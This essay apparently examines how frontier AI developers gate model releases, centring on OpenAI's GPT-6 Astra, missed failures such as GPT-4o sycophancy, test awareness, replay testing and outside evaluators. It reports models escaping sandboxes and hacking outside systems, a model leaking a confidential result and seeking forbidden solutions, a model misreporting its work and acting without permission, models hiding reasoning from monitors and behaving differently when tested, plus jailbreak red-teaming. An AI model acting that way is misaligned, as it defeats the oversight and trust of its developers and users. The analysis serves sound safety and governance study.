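Researchers have tried many ways to counter the rare-target effect, and most have failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues, including forcing people to slow down and having them search in pairs. Only a burst of searches with common targets and feedback on accuracy helped, and it also caused more false alarms.

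Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had 102 students search among Ls for a letter T that appeared in 10 percent of the displays. When the researchers added 50 displays with known targets and told people afterwards where the target was, people found more of the real targets without raising more false alarms. Whether the extra displays came in one block or were scattered throughout made no clear difference. But in a second experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit depended on how often the extra displays contained the matching kind.

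Seeding defects may improve a review as well as measure it, but mainly by making reviewers better at finding defects that resemble the planted ones. The benefit is also uncertain outside the laboratory. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each mammogram, and Becker and colleagues note that studies have reached different conclusions about whether a second reader reduces the rare-target effect.

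Planting defects is still worth trying with reviewers who approve only a few releases a year. They may go years without seeing a serious defect, and a planted one lets them practise stopping a release before a real defect requires it.

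## How frontier AI developers decide to release a model

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, less than four weeks after announcing that the model might have a "critical" level of skill at cyberattacks. OpenAI published a lot about what happened in between, so Astra is a good example of how a frontier developer decides whether to release a model.

### From training to release

In OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, an outline from November 2026, the company describes separate protections for research, for use by its own staff and for public release. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra went through roughly these steps, some of which overlapped:

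1. Checks before internal use: Astra had to pass alignment tests, which check whether a model respects the limits people set for it. A period of restricted use followed before OpenAI's staff could use it widely for coding.
2. Capability tests: OpenAI and outside firms measured how well Astra could do dangerous things, such as attacking computer systems.
3. Comparison with thresholds: OpenAI compared the results with its safety framework, called the Preparedness Framework, which sets a High and a Critical level for each type of risk.
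4. Safeguard tests: OpenAI measured how often the model refuses dangerous requests and how often separate monitoring software catches what the model lets through.
5. Red-teaming: people and other AI models deliberately tried to get harmful help from Astra.
6. Internal advice: a Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, based partly on an internal report about the safeguards.
7. Decision: OpenAI's leadership determined that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch.
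8. System card: OpenAI published its account of the tests, including a summary of the internal report, on the day of release.

In the cyberattack tests, experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and told it to find a way in, without hints. After 29 hours it broke into a version that turned out to lack some protections, and 12 hours later it had adapted the attack to the official release. It also took control of a well-defended operating system within 12 hours.

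The biology results depended more on judgement. One test has 60 questions about laboratory know-how that people rarely write down, and OpenAI treats a score of 80 percent as a warning sign. Astra scored 63 percent, but it had declined to answer many of the questions fully. Because a refusal can hide what a model knows, OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every such refusal as a correct answer. Astra's score was then 90 percent. Astra scored above OpenAI's warning levels on three of the four tests of this kind, so OpenAI treated it as High risk in biology, although further laboratory studies could still change that conclusion. OpenAI chose this cautious counting method, as well as the tests and the warning levels.

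Red-teamers looked for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to drop its refusals. Four outside firms found no serious ones, but OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got help with building cyberattacks, and the company added protections against them. For much of the internal red-teaming, OpenAI's testers had access to Astra's private reasoning and the rules behind its safeguards. The outside firms learned which safeguard had blocked them, which is more than an ordinary user can see but probably much less useful than the access OpenAI's testers had.

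### Who advises, who decides and who can overrule

By December 2025 twelve companies had published safety frameworks, and nine of these set conditions for halting a release, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models. Companies revise their frameworks often, and this table describes the versions in that comparison:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
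|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 2.2 | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.0 |
| Who advises | Safety Advisory Group of senior staff | Internal teams and outside experts | Teams that prepare the safety argument |
| Who decides | The chief executive or someone the chief executive names | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | An internal governance body, such as a safety council |
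| Who can overrule | The board | No explicit veto, but the board and a trust that elects directors hear of the decision first | Not specified |
| What the company publishes | System card | System card and summaries of its risk assessments | Model card, a similar document |

At all three companies, the people who decide whether to release a model work for the company that wants to release it. OpenAI explicitly gives its board the power to reverse a decision, but the board can use that power only if it learns about a problem in time.

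These rules have since changed. Anthropic had agreed to pause development if its models reached certain capabilities, but it softened that language in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*. OpenAI has added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet EU requirements. In August 2026 it said it would revise the Preparedness Framework, and in late September it was still working on rules for documenting safety during training. OpenAI kept its division of roles at least until the Astra release, when leadership made the decision after the advisory group gave its recommendation.

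A California law now requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. This makes the framework's commitments legally binding, but developers still write them, so they can avoid violations by committing to less.

*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that at the end of July OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks and divided its work among existing teams. OpenAI denies disbanding it and says that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. In both accounts, different people are responsible for different risks, which may work well as long as somebody still looks at how the risks combine.

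### How long the tests take

OpenAI launched its GPT-4o model in May 2024. In July, the Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into one week and had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the team responsible for the tests told the newspaper that a week had been enough to complete them, but that it was not the best way to work.

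In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days for testing that had once taken months. Some had less than a week to test its o3 model. One person who tested GPT-4 in 2022 and 2023 was given six months, and said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI responded that automation had made its tests more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, said that the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

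OpenAI has not said how long it tested Astra in total, but its announcements give some of the dates. It first warned about the model on 7 August, after a few days of evaluations. It declared the safeguards sufficient 25 days later and released the model two days after that. The extra testing and the work on safeguards therefore took under four weeks together, for a model that OpenAI had publicly called potentially critical. The UK's AI Security Institute, one of the outside testers, noted that limited time had reduced the depth of its analysis.

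The number of days spent on testing is a poorer measure of how much testing was done than it used to be. One part of the automated red-teaming used around 200,000 chip-hours, about as much as 300 chips running continuously for four weeks. A team of people in 2022 could not have tried nearly as many attacks. But automation mostly speeds up tests that somebody has already thought of. If people need two months with a model to notice an unexpected ability, more chips may not shorten that by much.

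### The Astra pause

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test escaped their sandbox, an isolated environment, and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Astra was not involved. OpenAI stopped some research, and for two weeks it paused reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, on the latest models it intended to release.

On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded from new test results that it could not rule out the Critical level of cyber capability for Astra, as it explained the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model reaches this level if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

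OpenAI's framework requires safeguards at the Critical level during development as well as before release. The company therefore paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring every use in which Astra could act through software tools. Nobody had to prove that Astra was dangerous, just as NASA's engineers did not have to prove in 2009 that Discovery was unsafe.

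OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reported that many Astra workloads were still paused and that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold. It also described a new rule for the most serious monitoring alerts, under which staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. Monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

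OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. On 1 September, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it announced that Astra did meet the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. The evidence of danger had become stronger since 7 August, so OpenAI's case for release rested on better protection:

- Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of cyberattack jailbreaks, compared with 59 percent for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.
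- OpenAI kept the most advanced cyber abilities for vetted users. Under the standard settings Astra completed 2.4 percent of requests to build a demonstration attack, compared with 92 percent under the settings for approved defenders.
- New monitoring software reads Astra's reasoning and actions when it uses tools, and can stop a task. It runs alongside the work, so some harm could happen before it steps in.
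- Inside the company, OpenAI encrypted copies of the model, restricted access to them and isolated risky work from the internet.

OpenAI also staged the release, but the first stage was short. A limited group of organisations got Astra first, and paying users were due to get it "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A few days is enough to notice an obvious fault, but probably not a problem that develops slowly.

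OpenAI disclosed a weakness in the monitoring. In one test, researchers told Astra to give wrong answers on purpose and hide that they were deliberate. A monitor that read its reasoning caught less than 11 percent of these answers, compared with nearly all of the previous model's. In other tests, Astra broke fewer rules than its predecessor. The framework has thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, but none for how hard a model can become to monitor before OpenAI must hold it back. Leadership had to make that judgement itself.

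OpenAI has said that its leadership made the final decision, but the system card does not name who was involved or quote the advisory group's recommendation. The group appears to have supported the release. OpenAI also seems to have announced that the safeguards were sufficient before testing was finished, since the same post described a new wave of red-teaming as still under way. It could still have delayed the launch if those tests had gone badly, but by then it had told the public that Astra was coming soon.

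### Why Anthropic did not pause

On 14 August, a week after OpenAI's first announcement, Anthropic published a 186-page report on its own models. Anthropic argued that it would not have to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the report's safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. Anthropic says these safeguards prevent the kinds of misbehavior that might require a pause.

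That could be true. OpenAI stopped partly because its research systems did not meet the new security standard, and a company that already met such a standard would have less reason to stop. A pause can therefore indicate that a company is cautious, that it has fallen behind, or both.

But there are reasons not to take Anthropic's word for it. Its models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests, after someone accidentally gave them an internet connection. The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber tests, and Axios reports that most came from Anthropic's Mythos 5. Mythos 5's share may partly reflect how much the institute tested each model, but it is still hard to reconcile with the idea that Anthropic had the problem under control and OpenAI did not.

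Both companies were preparing to go public at the time, so they had financial reasons to keep releasing models and to look responsible. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom told Axios that the length of such efforts would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for companies to verify alignment internally.

### Staff concerns about unreleased models

In November 2026 the concern shifted to unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely, and that these models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others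 wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

These sources are anonymous, and worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter, so we can't tell from the article what share of staff agree. Some of their account fits the public evidence. They said the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or invent a cover story for the people monitoring them, and OpenAI had already reported that Astra was better at controlling what its reasoning reveals. According to Fortune (2026), Marks, an Anthropic researcher who resigned in September, also said that senior employees were the most concerned and that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

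OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed the start of training for a recent model to allow for more security. In Mills's account, neither company disputed that the strongest models are hard to control. Anthropic's reply is a little more informative because it describes a delay that has already happened.

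Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic answered, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and the Hugging Face break-in supports this. The models involved were in a test, so a check at public release could not have prevented it. OpenAI had weaker safeguards on some of the models it was testing than on its public products, and it believes the safeguards on those products would have prevented the break-in.

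Anthropic has a similar gap between what it uses and what it releases. Its August report described an unreleased "Model 2" that its staff used heavily for coding and generating data. The company had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). If a developer only does a serious review before public release, it may never do one for a model like this.

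OpenAI has started to move its checks earlier. It now requires alignment tests before wide internal use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a complete argument backed by evidence that the risk is acceptable, as in aviation or nuclear power, though OpenAI calls that standard aspirational. Checking earlier seems right for the same reason that privacy assessments work better before anyone has built the database.

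### Which gates have visibly changed a release

The capability thresholds have the best record. The finding about Astra led to a public warning, a pause in some work, stronger safeguards and limits on who could use its cyber abilities. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model would help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. In both cases the company acted without waiting for proof.

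It is harder to say how much of the Astra delay the threshold caused. OpenAI had already paused some training because of the Hugging Face break-in, and it would probably have tightened security even without the threshold. The threshold seems to have had more influence on the Astra-specific measures that followed on 7 August, such as monitoring every use in which the model had access to tools.

Neither case shows that a threshold can stop a release altogether. Axios reported at the time of the pause that OpenAI would eventually release Astra, so only the timing and protections were undecided. A review that leads to fixes is still effective, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell what result would have made the company abandon the release.

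OpenAI also added safeguards to Astra against jailbreaks that its own red-teaming found. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused internal access to a long-running model after monitoring revealed failures that its tests had missed, and later restored limited access with new safeguards. By contrast, OpenAI withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update in 2025 after it had already reached the public.

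The advisory group and the final decision are much harder to judge. The public record could look the same if the group had objected to Astra, or had approved it on conditions that leadership rejected. OpenAI also keeps the full safeguards report secret, with good reason, because parts of it could help attackers. But that reason does not apply to a statement of whether the advisers agreed.

Even the length of the delay is unknown, because OpenAI has not said when it originally meant to release Astra. The gate delayed the release by a few weeks if the planned date was mid-August, but may have barely delayed it if the date was early September.

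A model may go unreleased for reasons other than a failed review. Anthropic described Model 2 as one of many exploratory versions that it never intended to release, so its absence from the market is not evidence that a review stopped it. A company could show that its review had stopped a model by publishing a planned release date in advance and later publishing the finding that led it to cancel.

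The system card may differ from what the decision makers saw. On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI expanded the alignment section to explain that finding no failures in these tests does not show that a model will be reliable in other settings. On 22 September it corrected health results that a configuration error had affected. Publishing such corrections is good practice, but readers can't tell whether OpenAI's leaders had the fuller warning about the alignment tests when they approved the release.

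## What pre-release tests of AI models have missed

OpenAI has published accounts of two models with problems that its own tests missed. One was an update to GPT-4o that reached the public in April 2025, and the other was a long-running model that only OpenAI's staff had used.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it agreed with users and flattered them far too much. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring an earlier version the next day.

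The update had gone through a full review, and all three kinds of failure occurred along the way:

| Step | Result | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behavior | Good | Nobody looked: no release test measured sycophancy |
| Safety tests | Good | Nobody looked: the tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users liked it | OpenAI looked but missed it: the trial measured what users liked |
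| Hands-on testing by experts | Some said the model "felt" slightly off | Testers noticed something, but OpenAI says they did not flag sycophancy explicitly |
| Decision | Launch | OpenAI had a warning and released the update anyway |

The user trial was misleading. OpenAI had added a new reward to the model's training, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often like agreement, so this probably pushed the model towards flattery. OpenAI then judged the result partly by the same ratings. In a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that the company tried several versions on users and that the winner stood out because people preferred its answers and came back more often. If flattery brings people back, a trial like this will tend to pick the most flattering version.

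OpenAI's failure to test for sycophancy before release is hard to excuse. The company's published rules for its models discouraged sycophancy, and its rival Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. OpenAI was researching related problems but had not made that research part of its release process.

Accounts differ on how much the expert testers knew. OpenAI says some of them were more concerned about changes in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. If the employees are right, people inside OpenAI had identified the defect before launch, and the main failure was the decision to launch anyway. A sycophancy test would still have helped by giving the team a number to weigh against the trial results.

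Willison (2025), a software developer, wrote in a commentary on OpenAI's account that the biggest mistake was letting the automated tests and user trials overrule the experts. That seems right for this launch, but it doesn't mean a vague doubt should always block a release. OpenAI hasn't said how often its testers feel uneasy about a version that turns out to be fine. A better rule might be to delay the release long enough to investigate the doubt with a specific test. The testers thought the model was off, and a few days of comparing how it responded to good ideas and to bad ones could have shown why.

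### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat behavior problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch. It said it would do so based on rough measurements or testers' impressions, even when user trials looked good.

For a long time outsiders could not check OpenAI's fixes. Four former US government technologists noted in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (July 2025) that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of them and had not arranged independent verification. They also asked who had approved the April update, which OpenAI's account does not say. Commercial pressure also continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the newer, safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year.

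The best evidence that OpenAI kept its promise came in September 2026, when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. Zeff (2026) reports in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the company had planned to release it in October. The model was more capable than its predecessors, but it was less honest than the previous one about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it wasn't reliable enough to release.

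OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did poorly on alignment tests, shows that behavior alone can stop a release there, at least when tests show a clear decline. There has been no public test of the harder part of OpenAI's promise, which is to stop a release when the measurements look good and only the testers' impressions are bad, as in April 2025. The cancellation also followed a summer of incidents with AI systems across the industry, when releasing a more deceptive model would have been unusually hard to defend.

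### The long-running model

The second model could work by itself for very long periods, and OpenAI had used it to disprove a well-known mathematical conjecture. A limited group of staff used it under monitoring. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the model took unwanted actions that none of the existing tests had revealed. In one case, it published a result it had been told to share only inside the company. In another, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve itself.

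OpenAI missed this mostly because it didn't look for it. It had designed its tests for models that work for shorter periods, and earlier models had usually stopped when they met a restriction, while the new one often kept trying. OpenAI's controls also checked one action at a time, but a series of harmless-looking steps can have an unacceptable result.

OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures. It found that the model became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and trained it to remember them better. It also added a monitor that follows the whole task and can pause it, and made it easier for users to see what the model was doing. OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low-severity. It restored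 limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards.

Encouragingly, staff found the problem while few people were using the model. The evidence that the repair worked is weaker. OpenAI gives no detection rates, and "no serious evasion" means only that it noticed none. The replay covered situations much like those that had prompted the new safeguards, so it shows little about failures nobody has seen yet.

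### Why tests differ from use

In one task, the long-running model worked for about an hour before it got past a restriction. A half-hour test would have missed this, even if repeated a thousand times.

Unmeasured behavior is a problem in any review, but it is worse with a general-purpose product. By the time of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI's tests had not kept up with how people used ChatGPT. Many people were asking it for deeply personal advice, which OpenAI says had been less common a year earlier and had not been a primary focus of its safety work.

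Testing changes separately can also miss their combined effect. OpenAI often tests small adjustments to training individually before merging them into one model. The April update changed how the model used feedback, its memory of earlier conversations and more recent data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they may have tipped the model into sycophancy. Suppose a test can reliably detect only a rise in flattery of five points or more, and three changes each add three points. Each change passes, but the combined model is nine points worse. Testing the combined model, as OpenAI did, is the right remedy, but it only helps with behavior that somebody measures.

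### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell when it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use. To measure how recognisable tests are, OpenAI researchers gave GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). It classed 98.9 to 100 percent of the records from each group of ordinary tests as tests, compared with 5.38 percent of real conversations. The format, such as an exam-style question, often revealed that a record came from a test.

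That experiment shows only what a model can work out when asked, so Williams and colleagues also searched the model's written reasoning to see what it thinks about while working. The share of runs in which GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that it was being tested was 1.2 percent in one group of alignment tests and 26.8 percent in another. In real conversations, the share was 0.018 percent.

Newer models show more awareness of being tested. The research group Apollo had three days to test GPT-6 Astra before release, and OpenAI published Apollo's findings in the model's system card. Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 41.1 percent of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6 percent at the highest. For the older GPT-5.5, the figure was 27.7 percent at the high setting. Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and the short testing time, the low rates of misbehavior it found were not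 substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

Models can also recognise tests without saying so in their written reasoning. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Mythos 5 model often does this. For an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's researchers examined the model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of that work, reports that in about 29 percent of transcripts from the main set of behavior tests, they found signs that the model considered it might be in a test.

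Suppose, as a hypothetical worst case, that a model breaks a rule in 2 percent of the tasks it does not recognise as tests, and never in those it does. If it recognises 99 percent of tests, only about ten in a thousand test runs could reveal the problem, and there is an 82 percent chance that none of them will.

Recognising a test is not enough to make a model behave well. In one of OpenAI's tests, researchers set a trap by placing a forbidden shortcut near a very hard cybersecurity problem. Astra never attacked the shortcut, while the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 55.4 percent of runs. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that Astra probably recognised the test. It may have, but Sol's reasoning included thoughts about how the trap was built, and Sol still attacked the shortcut in most runs.

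Suspecting that its environment is simulated can even make a model behave worse. In simulated cybersecurity exercises run by the UK's AI Security Institute, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in two of 500 when they ruled out internet access more explicitly. Astra often considered that the environment might be fake, so it might have been more careful with real targets. The institute doesn't find this very reassuring, because in earlier incidents other companies' models had wrongly decided that parts of a real environment were simulated before they acted.

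### Replaying real use

Developers can make tests less recognisable by building them from real use. Williams and colleagues took conversations with an older model, removed identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user. They had the new model write the next reply and used another model to check the replies for misbehaviour. The results give a forecast of how often each problem will occur, which the developer can check after release.

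Researchers compared this replay method with OpenAI's usual sets of difficult prompts across several GPT-5 models. When the rate of a problem changed by at least half after a release, the replays had correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 92 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for the difficult prompts. A replay would also have revealed one new problem before launch, in which GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search.

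The forecasts can still be badly wrong. The same calculator problem turned up in GPT-5.4 at a rate of 35.2 per 100,000 replies, about 21 times the forecast of 1.7. Williams and colleagues blame most of their large errors on differences between the replay system and the real one. Overall, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming each problem would stay as common as before, because many of the rates had barely changed.

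Replays are harder to make convincing when a model uses tools, because another model has to invent what the tools return. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with Astra and found 34 serious incidents, compared with 73 for Sol. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6 percent of the replays, compared with 0.76 percent for the original tasks, which a mix of models had done. Astra's advantage did not shrink when OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model mentioned a test, which suggests that the comparison is sound even if the exact rates are unreliable.

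The main weakness of replaying past conversations is that it can miss rare disasters. If a catastrophic failure happens once in ten million conversations, a replay of one million has only about a 10 percent chance of including it. Old conversations also can't show what people will do with an ability that earlier models lacked. Developers therefore still need tests that search for the worst cases, even though models recognise such tests most easily.

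### Review before internal use

Most gates control public release, but the long-running model misbehaved before it was released. Staff may also give a model access to code, computing power and internal documents that no customer would give it. In its risk assessment for Mythos Preview, Anthropic considers the possibility that a model could use such access to tamper with its developer's systems or decisions, for instance by altering the results of safety research. A later release review could then rely on evidence that the model had corrupted. This is a strong reason to have a gate before staff start using a model for important work.

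Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before giving more of its staff access to Mythos Preview as an agent. According to *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, an analysis by the security think tank IST, Anthropic acknowledged that the most concerning behavior appeared only later, in monitored internal use. Anthropic also said that long tasks on networked systems were hard to test in a short time. IST concludes that testing before deployment is necessary but can't be the main means of control.

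Suppose a model does something unacceptable once in every 2,000 hours of work, on average. A review that runs 100 copies for 24 hours covers 2,400 hours of work, so it has about a 70 percent chance of revealing the behavior. But if the behavior appears only on the third day of a single task, a 24-hour review cannot reveal it, however many copies run.

Longer reviews delay internal use. If a developer gives its staff 20 new versions a year, reviewing each for a day means 20 days of waiting in total, and reviewing each for a week means 140. Reviewers who see 20 similar versions may also start approving them out of habit. Safety researchers need access to a model to find out what is wrong with it, so a strict ban on internal use would delay the work that the review depends on. Testing can also do harm. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned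 models from "very low" to "low", because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain.

It makes more sense to review each increase in access than to hold one large review. A short review could decide whether a few people may use the model on isolated systems, with monitoring that can stop the model. Before the model gets network access, permission to run for days or a role in safety research, reviewers would look at what happened at the previous level of access. Most new versions would need only the short review. OpenAI's checks on Astra before wide internal use were close to this approach.

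Later reviews matter because people supervise a model less closely as they come to trust it. The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* reports that Anthropic's staff found the model so reliable that they used it broadly, often with more access and less human involvement than they had allowed earlier models. In the rare cases when it failed, it took reckless measures to finish a difficult task. Each increase in access may have been reasonable given the model's record, but a record built under close supervision is weaker evidence of how the model will behave without that supervision.

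### Can staged release replace prior review?

Citing the long-running model, OpenAI argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behavior, so developers need testing, limited release and the ability to reverse course. This is a more moderate position than relying on staged release instead of tests.

Staged release suits harm that appears early and can be reversed, provided someone is measuring it. The GPT-4o update met these conditions only in part, even though it looks like an ideal case. The small user trial was itself a first stage, and the update passed it because OpenAI was measuring approval rather than harm. Once everyone had the new version, users complained loudly, and OpenAI decided within two days to withdraw it.

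The withdrawal did not remove the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to a version from late March that was also sycophantic, because an older one would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI did not release a less flattering default model until August. A developer that relies on being able to reverse a release should check in advance that it has a sound version to go back to.

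Pre-release tests are less likely to catch harm that develops over weeks or months. The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT; nine went to hospital and three died. These cases don't prove that the model caused the crises. Some users spent weeks or months in such conversations, and OpenAI was not searching for signs of distress at the time. After August, it estimated that 0.07 percent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, a trial with 10,000 people would include about seven such users, some of whom would have been ill anyway, and a trial of a few days would probably end before anyone noticed a change.

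Trials can also miss rare harms. If none of 10,000 users comes to serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about three in 10,000. At that rate, 150,000 of the around 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week in the spring of 2025 would come to serious harm.

Some harm can't be reversed. OpenAI quickly closed the long-running model's unauthorised public submission, but other people had already seen the method and used it in their own work. That did no obvious damage, but dangerous information would have spread just as easily. Restricting a model to a small group of users doesn't limit the harm either if one user, or the model itself, can do enormous damage in an afternoon. Giving a model's most dangerous abilities only to vetted users lowers the risk of misuse, but it doesn't protect against a model that acts against its users' wishes.

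The case for review before release is clearest when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who downloads them can run the model without the developer's monitoring, change it, or train away its refusals, and the developer can't recall the copies. The developer can first offer the model through its own service for a few months and learn from how people use it. But those users can't alter the weights, so before publishing them, the developer also has to test what the model can do with its safeguards removed.

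## Outside review of frontier models

A developer runs most of the tests on its own model and decides whether to release it. Outsiders examine some models before release. These reviewers include nonprofits and firms that have an agreement with the developer, the UK's AI Security Institute, and US government agencies. None of them formally approves or refuses a release, so their influence depends on what they can see, how long they have and what they may publish.

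### METR's tests

METR is funded by donations. According to its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, it does not accept payment for evaluating models, although companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI give it access and free use of their models.

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, METR (2026) had access to the model for 10 business days, through the kind of connection ordinary software developers use. METR gave the model five tasks to help judge whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. METR drafted a summary for the system card, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final text. METR warned that it had not set out to verify whether Anthropic complied with its own thresholds, and had not assessed the model's alignment. Someone who sees METR's name in the system card could easily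 assume that it had done both.

Other tests have been about as short. According to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, METR had three weeks for GPT-5 and two for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, assessed GPT-5.5 in eight days. METR had preliminary results on GPT-5 on 1 August 2025, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August. If the results had been alarming, OpenAI would have had six days to investigate, probably with a launch already planned.

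In an older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had not intended to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. It also tests some models, including several from the Chinese company DeepSeek, after release and without the developer's involvement. It can publish those results without anyone's permission, but they come too late to affect the release.

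### What closer access revealed

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. METR can meet that condition by refusing payment, but a consulting firm that sells, or hopes to sell, other services to Anthropic would find it harder.

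The first results appeared on 5 November. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic had estimated that AI was speeding up its research a lot but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was a speedup of just under two times, and Anthropic considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. Readers of the public version could not tell how close the estimate was to a doubling.

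METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low. But it thought those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the assessment. METR shared its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss.

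That is much better than a silent edit, but other researchers still can't check the reasoning. METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR instead of Anthropic. This is an improvement because METR has less to gain from a reassuring answer, although it needs Anthropic's goodwill to keep its access.

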